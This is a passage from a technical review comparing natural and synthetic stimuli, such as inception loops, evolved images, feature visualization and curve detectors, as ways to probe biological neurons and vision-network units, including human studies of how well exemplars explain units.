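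They then tried the model on simple patterns. People find a fine pattern harder to see on a background of fine bands than on one of coarse bands, because similar patterns mask each other. In the model, a coarse background reduced the response to a fine pattern by as much as a fine background did. Anyone can see this is wrong by looking at the stimuli, but the ratings had not penalized it because the database included many kinds of distortion but no systematic set of patterns on backgrounds of different scales.

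Allowing suppression between scales did not solve the problem at first, even with weights that fell off with the difference in scale, because the weights were mismatched to the energy in the filters. Suppose a coarse background produces 10 units of energy and a fine one produces 1, and a filter for fine detail gives them weights of 0.5 and 1. The coarse background then contributes 5 to the suppression and the fine one only 1, when the fine one should contribute more. Reducing the coarse weight to 0.05 makes the contributions 0.5 and 1. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues made changes of this kind by hand, guided by the artificial patterns, and the model then showed the right masking. Its correlation with the ratings did not change significantly.

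So the database could not distinguish a model with the correct masking from one without it. More ratings of the same kind would not have resolved this ambiguity, which also arose with the detector of "eye" or "eye or face". The researchers mention a similar problem in the first stage. When they fitted it together with the last stage, the relation between light and perceived brightness came out almost linear, although it is known to be strongly nonlinear. They suspect that the photographs covered too small a range of brightness to require a stronger nonlinearity.

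Martinez-Garcia and colleagues checked only that the model followed the right trend, not that it matched measured thresholds, and their model is far smaller than a deep network. They propose alternating between large sets of photographs, which establish a model's main behaviour, and small sets of artificial patterns, which correct the details. A natural database built for the purpose could also do some of the correcting, and they point to one that records how visible carefully controlled patterns are on natural backgrounds. The retina networks may have avoided the problem partly because natural scenes already contained the relevant changes in light and movement.

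The fly model showed a milder version of this ambiguity. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 copies with the same wiring on the same film. The copies fell into three groups for the cell type T4c, which prefers upward motion in real flies. One group preferred upward motion, another preferred downward, and the third had no preferred direction. Their average errors on the film task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group did best, but its error was only about 1% lower than the worst group's.

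Moving edges separate these groups. A researcher who knows that T4c prefers upward motion can discard the other two groups, and the remaining copies also have the correct preferences for brightening or darkening in Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that feed into T4. One measurement with an artificial stimulus therefore determined properties of three cell types that the film had left uncertain.

### Optimizing an image and showing it back to the neuron

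Synthetic stimuli can also do more than test a fitted model. The researcher can ask which image the model predicts will excite a neuron most, and then find out in the animal whether it does. Walker and Sinz, with eight colleagues, called this procedure an inception loop in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They carried it out in V1 of five awake mice, in four steps:

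1. They recorded from more than 2,000 neurons per mouse while showing 5,000 different natural images once and another 100 ten times each. Each image stayed on for half a second, with a short grey interval before the next, so a session needed about an hour and a half of viewing.
2. They trained a network overnight to predict the responses. Its core had three layers, and it took account of the direction of the mouse's gaze, the size of its pupil and whether it was running.
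3. They chose 150 neurons in each mouse that responded reliably and that the model predicted reasonably well. For each one they optimized an image, starting from random pixels, until the predicted response stopped rising.
4. Over the following days they found the same neurons under the microscope, and showed them the optimized images with average brightness and contrast matched to those of the comparison images.

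For a linear-nonlinear cell, the best image of a given contrast has the same shape as the filter. For example, the imaginary cell with weights −1, +2 and −1 gives 2 for a slit on the middle strip and about 2.45 for a pattern of equal contrast shaped like the weights. For the standard model of a complex cell, the best image is a Gabor, a small patch of grating that fades out towards its edges. If either of these older models were right, the optimized images in step 3 would look like Gabors.

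Many of the optimized images contained sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular dotted textures. Walker and Sinz compared each one with the cell's estimated linear filter, the best Gabor, the best natural patch and the complete photograph containing that patch. They used the model to pick the Gabor from a fine grid of candidates and the natural patch from 5,000 new photographs, which they cropped to the size and position of the optimized image and matched in contrast.

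| Compared with | Neurons | Optimized image drove the neuron more | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural patch | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Complete photograph | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The first row covers all five mice and the others only one. The optimized image significantly beat the Gabor in 62% of neurons and beat the natural patch in 35%. In most of the remaining neurons, the natural patch was about as good as the optimized image. The best natural patches also closely resembled the optimized images. The features these cells prefer are evidently common in photographs, and gratings capture them less well than natural patches do.

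For each neuron, the model predicted that on average about 80 of the 5,000 natural patches (1.6%) would produce more than half the response to the optimized image, and about 2 (0.04%) would produce more than three quarters of it. A physiologist who showed a few hundred photographs would probably miss the most effective ones.

The model was used to select both the natural patches and the optimized images. If its prediction was too low for a photograph that would have driven a neuron strongly, the table exaggerates the advantage of optimization. Other model errors put the optimized images at a disadvantage. Step 3 searches for pixels that raise the predicted response, whether or not they raise the real neuron's response, so it tends to find the model's mistakes. When the model is wrong, optimized images should therefore evoke weaker responses than predicted. They still usually evoked stronger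 responses than the natural patches, which is good evidence that the model was accurate near each neuron's peak.

An optimized image describes only part of a neuron's behaviour. When Walker and Sinz used the optimized images as linear filters, the images predicted responses to natural images less well than the ordinary filters did. The best image shows what drives a cell most strongly, but the cell's weaker responses can depend on other things. The best image also reveals little about which changes the cell tolerates. The search usually reached the same image from different random starts, so Walker and Sinz saw few obvious invariances in the cells they had selected. Later researchers used the same loop to look for invariances directly. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports that V1 neurons that receive a connection tend to be more invariant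 than the neurons that send it.

Willeke and colleagues adapted the loop to V4, where researchers have found it hard to choose parametric stimuli. They recorded 1,224 neurons from two macaques with a thin probe and took the core of their model from ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs. Because they couldn't record from the same cells the next day with this probe, they fitted the model and showed the optimized images within a single day, for up to six of the best-predicted neurons at a time. For comparison, they showed each neuron the seven natural patches, out of 5,000, with the highest predicted responses.

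In the 55 neurons tested this way, all from one monkey, the optimized images consistently produced stronger responses than the natural patches, although the two looked alike. The average correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.61 both on ordinary photographs and on the mixture of optimized images and selected patches.

The equal numbers are weaker evidence of generalization than they seem. The selected neurons were easier to predict than the whole population, whose average correlation was 0.43, and the results on the synthetic set varied more from neuron to neuron. The optimized images also had much the same simple statistics as the natural patches. The comparison did not include gratings or white noise, which would be further from the training photographs.

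### Searching with an image generator

Two other experiments from 2019 drove macaque neurons beyond their responses to natural images. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a deep network model of the visual system to design images for V4. The images pushed activity at chosen recording sites above its naturally occurring range, and the researchers could also raise or lower the activity of whole groups of sites with considerable independence. A site can pick up several neurons at once, so its best image isn't necessarily the best for any one of them.

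Carlos Ponce, Will Xiao and colleagues guided their search with the neuron's own firing instead of a model of the neuron, as in the earlier experiments with three-dimensional shapes in the inferotemporal cortex. According to Neuroscience News' *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons*, a genetic algorithm evolved images that activated neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. Without a model, the search can't exploit a model's mistakes. But every step uses recording time, whereas Walker and Sinz could run their searches for many neurons overnight.

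In both experiments, "more than natural images" means more than the natural images the researchers showed, and the gap would shrink if they searched a larger collection. The two experiments also don't settle how far optimized images exceed the best gratings. The mouse results in the table are the clearest evidence of that here.

The genetic algorithm did not change pixels directly. It changed a short list of numbers, $\mathbf{z}$, which a separate network called a generator turned into an image, $G(\mathbf{z})$. The search was for the $\mathbf{z}$ that maximizes the neuron's response $r$:

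$$\max_{\mathbf{z}}\; r\big(G(\mathbf{z})\big)$$

Searching a few thousand numbers is easier than searching every pixel, and the generator produces shapes and textures instead of noise. But the search can only find images that the generator can make. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes the generator's training. Its makers recorded the activity in a later layer of a network that classifies photographs, then trained the generator to reconstruct each photograph from that activity. The training also rewarded images that a second network could not tell from real ones.

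For example, suppose a neuron has a filter with weights 1 and −0.5 for two neighbouring points, and the researcher keeps the sum of the squared brightnesses at 1. The best image has values of about 0.89 and −0.45 and gives a response of 1.12. If the generator has learned from photographs to make only images in which neighbouring points are equally bright, its best image has values of 0.71 and 0.71 and gives a response of only 0.35. The researcher would then conclude that the cell responds best to uniform patches.

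Real generators are much less restrictive. The one in these experiments can also make patterns that resemble no object, and an enormous number of combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures. It still makes some images more easily than others, and it biases the search towards images that share features with photographs. When an evolved image looks like part of a face or an animal, the likeness could come from the neuron, the generator or both. Researchers can check this in an artificial network, where they can measure a unit's response to as many images as they like. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evaluated the generator and genetic algorithm on such units for this reason in *XDream*.

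Even without a generator, the model can introduce a similar influence. Willeke and colleagues found that their optimized images for V4 fell into groups, such as fur, grids, curves and eye-like shapes, and that these resembled the features of units in networks trained to classify images. Their own model was built on such a network, so some of the resemblance may have come from that network. In the assessment published with the work, the editors call the evidence generally solid but ask for more controls on how the results depend on the choice of model.

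A neuron can also respond strongly to images that don't resemble each other, and no choice of generator removes this limit. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The three may share some small feature that people overlook. An optimized image might isolate that feature, or it might show only one of several ways to excite the neuron.

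### Natural and artificial best stimuli from the same model

The fly model lets researchers compare the two kinds of best stimulus while everything else stays the same. For every cell type, Lappalainen and colleagues found the clip from *Sintel*, including rotated and reflected copies, that gave the highest response in the model. They also computed an artificial stimulus by numerical optimization and identified the best simple moving edge.

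The best clip contains much that has nothing to do with the cell, because the scene extends beyond its receptive field. The researchers therefore made a cleaned version, $X'$, of the best clip, $X^*$, by minimizing

$$\sum_n \big(V(X^*)[n]-V(X')[n]\big)^2+\frac{1}{C}\sum_{n,c}\big(X'[n,c]-0.5\big)^2$$

where $V$ is the cell's predicted voltage, $n$ is the time step and $c$ is one of the $C$ points in the fly's field of view. The first term keeps the cell's response the same, and the second turns every point grey unless changing it would alter that response. What is left is a piece of film reduced to the part that matters to the cell, somewhere between a natural stimulus and an artificial one.

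For T4c, which responds to bright edges moving upwards, the cleaned clip began with a dark disc in the centre of the receptive field, followed by the bright edge. For T5c, which responds to dark edges, it was a bright disc and then a dark edge. An experimenter working from the textbook description of these cells would probably have tested each with its preferred edge, and would have had no reason to add the disc. The finding is so far a prediction of the model, and recording a T4c cell's responses to the edge with and without the disc would test it.

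## Dataset exemplars, optimized images and their counterparts in neuroscience

Lappalainen's group could compare a natural and an artificial best stimulus for the same fly cell because both came from one model. Researchers make the same comparison for units in networks that classify photographs. Many of the methods come from work on one such network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

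### Ranking real images

A channel produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image, so a researcher has to reduce the grid to a single number before ranking images by how strongly they activate the channel. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, averaged over all positions, ranked a random sample of about half of ImageNet's training images, and kept the nine with the highest averages.

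The choice of score affects which images rank highest. Suppose a channel has nine positions. One photograph gives 9 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, and another gives 2 everywhere. The first has the higher maximum (9 against 2), but the second has the higher average (2 against 1). Averaging therefore favours images that repeat a pattern, such as photographs of fabric, over images that contain one perfect instance of it.

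Nguyen and colleagues list several drawbacks of exemplars. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the researcher can't tell whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The most informative images may not be in the dataset. The nine images that activate a unit most may also show only one of the several kinds of image it responds to. One unit that seemed to detect faces, for example, responded to both human and lion faces.

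Looking further down the ranking helps with this last problem. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommends looking at images across the whole range of activation. The range extends below zero if the researcher ranks images by the unit's weighted sum, before the network replaces negative sums with zero. Images at the bottom contain what suppresses the unit.

### Optimizing an image

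An optimized image $\mathbf{x}^*$ is the solution to

$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\,\big[a(\mathbf{x}) - R(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

where $a(\mathbf{x})$ is the unit's activation and $R(\mathbf{x})$, the regularizer, is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like the kind the researcher wants. The program starts from random noise and repeats the step

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = \mathbf{x}_t + \epsilon_1\frac{\partial a}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} - \epsilon_2\frac{\partial R}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}$$

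For each pixel, the first derivative gives how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. A program can calculate it exactly because it has all of the network's weights. The constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the step sizes.

Suppose a unit takes the brightnesses of three strips as input, with weights 2, −2 and 0 and no threshold. Let $R$ be half the sum of the squared brightnesses, and let both step sizes be 0.5. The program starts from a blank image (0, 0, 0), moves to (1, −1, 0), then to (1.5, −1.5, 0), and approaches (2, −2, 0), the unit's weights. Without the penalty $R$, the first two brightnesses would grow in magnitude without limit.

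This penalty is not enough for units deeper in a network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that the image fills with noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the unit responds strongly. Nguyen and colleagues show one that a network classified as a bell pepper, although no person would recognize it. The cause isn't fully clear, but part of it lies in layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which put checkerboard patterns into the derivatives. Researchers have tried many remedies, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sort them into three families:

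- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image slightly at each step. They suppress noise but also discourage real edges.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.
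- Learned priors restrict the search to images that resemble real ones, for example with a generator like the one in the macaque experiments. They give the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the prior.

The program also produces fewer fine patterns if it represents the image as a sum of gratings, scaled so that coarse and fine ones have equal energy. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a stricter version for larger networks, which holds the strength of every grating constant and searches only over the positions of their bands. This is meant to keep the image within the space of natural images, but fixed strengths alone can't guarantee that, since random images with the power spectrum of photographs look nothing like photographs.

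Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place these methods on a spectrum according to how strongly they constrain the image. An unconstrained search gives meaningless patterns, while the most constrained method searches only the dataset. If $R$ is zero for every image in ImageNet and infinite for every other image, then $\mathbf{x}^*$ is the top exemplar. Exemplars and optimized images are therefore solutions to the same optimization problem with different penalties. A weaker penalty lowers the risk of misleading correlations but moves the image further from those the network normally processes.

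### What optimization adds, and what exemplars still offer

*Feature Visualization* mainly argues that optimization separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show four units whose exemplars and optimized images suggest different things: baseballs or stripes, animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, and buildings or sky. Optimization is also more flexible, because a researcher can ask how an image would have to change to activate a second unit as well, which is difficult with a fixed collection of photographs.

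*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the strongest form of the causal argument, that everything in the optimized image is there because the program added it to make the unit fire more. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by an interpretability researcher, applies this to a unit that might detect a whole dog's head, only an ear, or something unrelated that tends to appear with dogs. If the unit were detecting a watermark in the background, the optimized image would contain the watermark, though the essay notes that regularization is an important caveat.

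The caveat matters in the three-strip example if the researcher also penalizes half the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring strips. The best image then changes from (2, −2, 0) to (0.75, −0.5, −0.25). The unit gives the third strip no weight, but the strip is now dark because its neighbour is dark and the penalty favours smooth images. Resetting it to 0 leaves the activation at 2.5, so by changing parts of the image and measuring the response, the researcher can discover that the third strip doesn't affect the unit.

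Real optimized images can contain such extras too. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. Other patterns appeared along the edges of the units' optimized images, but these were probably outside the area that affects the unit.

Even a faithful optimized image shows only the peak of a unit's response, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that a full description of a function generally requires more than its extreme values. For the imaginary unit that might detect eyes, an optimized image of an eye without a face would rule out "face" and "eye and face" but not "eye or face", because an eye alone would also activate an "eye or face" unit. The image also may not show what distinguishes one unit from another. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimized for a network's "hartebeest" output is likely to activate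 "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike.

Exemplars are better than optimized images at showing variety. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimized image contained eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Optimizing several images together, with an extra term that rewards differences between them, produced some images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. The exemplars were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

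The diversity term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, just to make the images differ. It can also mix natural categories, so that one unit's images show several kinds of ball without clearly separating footballs from golf balls. Some units respond to things with no obvious connection, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A single optimized image could easily miss two of the three. Olah and colleagues therefore use optimized images to establish what causes a unit to activate, and exemplars to check how it behaves in practice and whether a second kind of stimulus activates it.

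### Matching the methods with those of neuroscience

The obvious analogy pairs exemplars with films and optimized images with gratings. Comparing how researchers produce and use each kind of stimulus suggests different pairs:

| Evidence about a network unit | Nearest counterpart in neuroscience | Main remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Top dataset exemplars | Showing a neuron a picture collection and noting its best images | The collection can be the network's whole training set |
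| Photographs from every level of activation, labelled by hand | Testing a hypothesis on natural scenes | The labels are judgements by eye, not numerical predictions |
| Optimized images | Inception loops and evolved shapes | The search uses the unit's exact derivatives |
| Drawn curves and shapes | Gratings, bars and other parametric stimuli | Responses contain no noise |

A researcher who fits an encoding model to films uses every response, including the weak ones, while one who studies nine exemplars discards nearly all the responses and makes no numerical prediction. Studying exemplars is closer to Walker and Sinz's search for each neuron's best natural patch.

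The spike-triggered average is also a partial counterpart, but it subtracts the mean of all the stimuli, which removes anything common to the whole ensemble. Someone looking at nine photographs has to rely on memory to judge which features are common across the dataset. For example, Zimmermann and colleagues note that the important objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the center, so nine exemplars with a central object are weak evidence that the unit prefers objects in the center. The researcher would need to compare them with nine random images.

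The case for optimized images resembles Rust and Movshon's 2005 case for gratings. Both hold that correlations in photographs hide what drives a response. But gratings are very different from optimized images. A grating has a few variables, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The experimenter knows the statistics of her gratings but not those of an optimized image, and she designs a grating to test a particular hypothesis, such as that a cell prefers vertical bands.

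Optimization needs no hypothesis, which *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* counts as a strength. Nobody has a list of the functions a unit might perform, so an experimenter can't always name two candidates and design a stimulus to distinguish them. Rust and Movshon separate an exploratory phase, in which they accept natural stimuli, from a phase of testing hypotheses. Optimized images and dataset exemplars, which researchers choose for the responses they produce, both belong to the exploratory phase.

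Inception loops and evolved shapes match optimized images better, since they also come from a search for whatever drives one particular cell. The loops search with a model of the neuron, so the essay doubts that they can establish a cause in the same way. An image might contain something that activates the model's units but doesn't affect the real neuron. Walker and Sinz partly answered this doubt by showing that their images drove real neurons strongly, but a strong response doesn't prove that every part of an image contributed.

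### Curve detectors

Parametric stimuli have a much closer counterpart in *Curve Detectors* (2020), for which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues drew their own stimuli and also used exemplars and optimized images. They studied ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which seemed to detect curves at a different orientation. Curves suited this approach because they are easy to draw. Much of the detailed work was on one unit, 3b:379.

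Optimized images for these units always showed curves, even when the diversity term made the images differ from each other. The researchers also randomly sampled dataset exemplars from each level of activation. The exemplars that activated 3b:379 most had curves like the one in its optimized image. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

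Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so someone who saw only those could reasonably have called it a clock detector. To test on photographs whether it detects curves, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves with an opposing orientation. The groups corresponded closely to different ranges of activation.

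Some images activated the unit although he had put them in neither of the first two groups. The researchers visualized what the preceding layer had contributed to the response, and many of these visualizations revealed faint curves that he had missed. This check is biased towards the hypothesis, because the preceding layer contains units that detect lines and curves, so visualizations made from it will tend to show such shapes.

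Unit 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases, and strong activations are rare. Weighting each case by its activation better reflects what the unit contributes to the network. For example, if a unit's activation is 10 for each of 90 images and 300 for each of three others, both groups add up to 900, so the three strong responses are about 3% of the cases but half of the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the activation of 3b:379. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit fire wrongly.

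Orientation and curvature seemed to matter most in the exemplars, so the researchers drew curves that varied in both. The best drawings activated units by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average for ImageNet, and their orientation and curvature were similar to those in the optimized images. Changing the colour, brightness or texture made little difference. The researchers also drew angles to test whether the units respond to any shape with the right orientation. An angle activated a unit when one of its sides lined up with the unit's preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled the curve. Rounding off the corner raised the activation further.

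The three kinds of stimulus therefore point to the same preferred curve. This is informative because the methods have different weaknesses. Correlations in photographs could explain the exemplars but not the response to a plain drawing, and a regularizer could distort an optimized image but not an ImageNet photograph of a clock. The three results aren't fully independent, because the exemplars guided the choice of drawings and the same team made the stimuli and judged the results. Olah and colleagues also accept that their evidence doesn't rule out a second kind of stimulus that is rare or activates the units weakly.

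Each method also revealed something the others had missed or left unclear. The optimized images contained short lines at right angles to the curve. These lines weakly excite the units, and an experimenter drawing plain curves would have had no reason to add them. Cammarata and colleagues don't know why the units respond to the lines. They suggest that curves in the modern world often have such lines, as in the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face, or that the response is a side effect of how the network builds the detectors. If the first suggestion is right, it may also explain why so many exemplars were clocks.

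The drawings showed that the units are fragile, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations. In the next layer, unit 4a:406 seemed from the drawings to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Its exemplars showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which suggests that it detects tilted circles. With only drawn curves, an experimenter might have measured the extra responses precisely without understanding them.

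Researchers later used the drawn curves to test whether they understood how the network computes its response. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes curve detectors with weights that people set by hand. Across a range of radii and orientations, the detectors' responses to drawn curves approximately matched those of the units in InceptionV1.

### Shapes from macaque experiments

In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, the physiologists Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed AlexNet, an earlier network for classifying photographs, the same 362 parametric stimuli that had been used in experiments on macaque V4. The stimuli were 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations each. They then fitted each unit's responses with the model that physiologists had used for V4, which multiplies a bell-shaped tuning curve for curvature by another for the position of that curvature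 around the shape's edge.

Unit 113 in the second layer, for example, responded to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left. The correlation between the model's predictions and the unit's responses was 0.78, similar to good examples from V4. In an untrained copy of the network, only about 14% of units reached a correlation of 0.5, so most of the tuning came from training on photographs. The photographs that most strongly activated some of the V4-like units, particularly in the middle layers, were also consistent with a preference for the edges of objects. Drawn shapes and exemplars thus agreed in another network and another laboratory, though the researchers judged the photographs only qualitatively.

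The shapes worked less well deeper in the network. In the early layers they drove about as wide a range of responses as photographs did, but from the sixth of the eight layers onwards they drove only a third to a half of that range. Across all layers, 13% of units didn't respond to any shape. Olah and colleagues expected similar difficulty with InceptionV1, where drawing a controlled stimulus for a dog-head detector would take a three-dimensional model of a dog's head. Rust and Movshon had acknowledged the same difficulty in higher cortical areas.

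### Differences between networks and animals

Much of the older dispute was about how to use limited recording time. This constraint almost disappears in a network, which can easily process the 256,000 images of a balanced design with ten features. Researchers can also return to the same units later. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* adds that different laboratories can study the same units, while physiologists soon lose access to the neurons they have recorded. Because a channel reuses its weights at every position, the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1.

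Strange optimized images mean something different when researchers can compute exact derivatives of the system they are studying. In an inception loop, such an image may reflect only a mistake in the model of the neurons. When a search produces meaningless noise for a network unit, the unit does respond to that noise, so the image is accurate evidence about the unit. But it concerns inputs that almost never occur, and a researcher who wants to know how the unit responds to photographs has to set it aside.

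"Natural" also has a more precise meaning for a network than for an animal. A physiologist can only guess which scenes shaped an animal's visual system through evolution and experience, and a film from a camera on a cat's head only approximates them. A network's training set is a list of files, and researchers who have it can calculate how often each level of activation occurs in it, as Cammarata and colleagues did for ImageNet. But the training set isn't always available, as Nguyen and colleagues note, and researchers without it also have to guess which inputs shaped the network.

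A network like InceptionV1 usually doesn't adapt. Its weights are fixed after training, and it processes each image separately, so a unit gives the same response to a photograph whether the previous thousand images were forests or white noise. If a filter fitted to such a unit differs between noise and films, adaptation can't be the reason, although it could be in cat cortex or marmoset retina. The difference must come from how the researcher estimated the filter, or from a nonlinear response that no single filter can describe.

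## Tests of exemplars and optimized images in vision networks

The case for optimized images is that they isolate what causes a unit to respond, while exemplars mix the cause with whatever usually accompanies it. In the study of curve detectors, both kinds of image supported the same conclusion, but a case study can't show how often either kind misleads people. Since 2020, researchers have measured how well people predict a unit's responses after seeing each kind of image and checked whether networks process optimized images in the same way as photographs.

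### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believed was the first such experiment on a network's intermediate layers. On each trial, a participant saw two photographs from ImageNet and had to pick the one that strongly activated a particular channel of InceptionV1. The other photograph activated the channel very weakly. The screen also showed nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it least. These were either photographs or optimized images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. A control condition had no reference images.

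Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also varied the number of references. Guessing would give 50%.

| References on the screen | Participants | Correct with photographs | Correct with optimized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest only | 23 | 73% | about 65% |

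Without reference images, participants performed close to chance, so optimized images did help, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, people who saw photographs also gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often very confident in them.

Unfamiliarity with optimized images probably did not cause the gap, because people who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. The choice of channels did not explain it either. Borowski and colleagues compared randomly chosen channels with ones that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had selected as easy to interpret. Accuracy was slightly but not significantly higher for the selected channels, and people were still more accurate with photographs than with optimized images.

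The design favours photographs, because the two images the participant chooses between are natural and extreme. The exemplars and the correct answer come from the same end of the ranking, so they share the cause of the response and whatever tends to occur with it. The imaginary eye detector responded to 500 photographs, 490 of which contained a face. A participant who sees nine faces and wrongly concludes that the unit detects faces will choose correctly for those 490 photographs and guess for the other ten, for an expected score of 99%. A participant who correctly concludes from an optimized image that the unit detects eyes can score only one point higher, and first has to recognize the eye in a strange-looking picture.

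Borowski and colleagues expected this objection. They reply that natural test images are the right ones because people mostly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. They add that advocates of optimized images claimed these images capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because they don't have to look natural, and that this should have helped participants. The reply is convincing if the goal is to predict responses to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't settle which kind of image better shows what causes a unit to respond. On almost every trial, a participant who thinks the unit detects eyes would make the same choice as one who thinks it detects faces.

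### Covering part of a photograph

Reviewers and audiences raised this point, and in 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues, a team that included most of the same people, designed a task to test causal understanding. They reasoned that someone who knows what makes a unit respond should be able to predict how changing the image will affect the response.

They started from a photograph that activated a unit strongly and covered part of it with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the image. They calculated the unit's activation for every position of the square and kept the versions with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw both and had to choose the one that activated the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, the square might hide the head in one version and some grass in the other.

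Of the 323 crowdsourced participants, 50 took part in each of five conditions, which differed in their reference images:

- nine optimized images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four optimized images
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the unit
- no references

Participants were right in 67% of trials with optimized images, 66% to 67% with the three other kinds of reference, and 60% without any reference. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also took the test in every condition and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants, so careless answers probably don't explain the low scores.

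Much of this accuracy didn't depend on knowing anything about the unit. Choosing the version in which the photograph's main object is still visible is right 63% of the time, and so is choosing the one whose square hides the least varied patch of pixels. The reference images therefore added only about four points to what a person could achieve by looking at the two test images alone.

These results count against the claim that optimized images give people a special insight into causes, but they don't rule out a modest advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues report accuracies of 67 ± 4% for optimized images and 66 ± 3% for the lowest-scoring alternative (ranges are two standard errors). The combined range is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$, so the difference is 1 ± 5 points. A five-point advantage would be large in this task, where references of any kind improved accuracy by only about seven points.

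The square also cannot reliably separate possible causes of a unit's activation. If it hides a dog's eyes, it probably hides much of the face too, so someone who thinks the unit detects eyes and someone who thinks it detects faces will both expect the activation to fall. Neither will expect much change when the square covers grass. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the important part. Optimized images might help more with smaller and more precise changes.

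The photographs lost their advantage in this task. The move to online participants can't explain this, because photographs did better again when the team repeated its earlier experiment online. Their advantage therefore seems to depend on the first task, where they resemble one of the two possible answers. The blurred photographs showed participants exactly which patch of each reference mattered, as optimized images are supposed to do, but accuracy was still no higher. Part of the difficulty may be that some units have no preference that people can easily recognize, even when they know where to look.

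### Larger networks and harder questions

These experiments covered one network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the first task to test many more units, 767 from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. About 30 people judged each unit, and 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

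People scored around 80% for every network when they had photographs as references, and the newest networks were no easier to understand than InceptionV1. Photographs helped more than optimized images in every network where the researchers tested both. They didn't make optimized images for the two vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches, because there was no generally accepted way to do it.

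The team set the number of optimization steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit, so that the images were comparable in how well they activated it. Researchers had developed the method on InceptionV1, and it might otherwise have produced poor images for other networks. The team also included a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels, because optimized images for such networks usually contain less noise. People did significantly better with this network's optimized images than with those of the ordinary version, but still much worse than with photographs.

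For two networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by asking about photographs at the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation instead of the most extreme ones in ImageNet. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with optimized images.

The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the weaker photographs are less likely to have excited the units for a separate reason, which would have made the test unfair. But the references always came from the extreme end, while *Feature Visualization* recommends looking at photographs from the whole range. The result therefore shows that people learn little about a unit from its strongest images alone, and leaves open how much they would learn from a fuller set.

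### What people may be doing in these tasks

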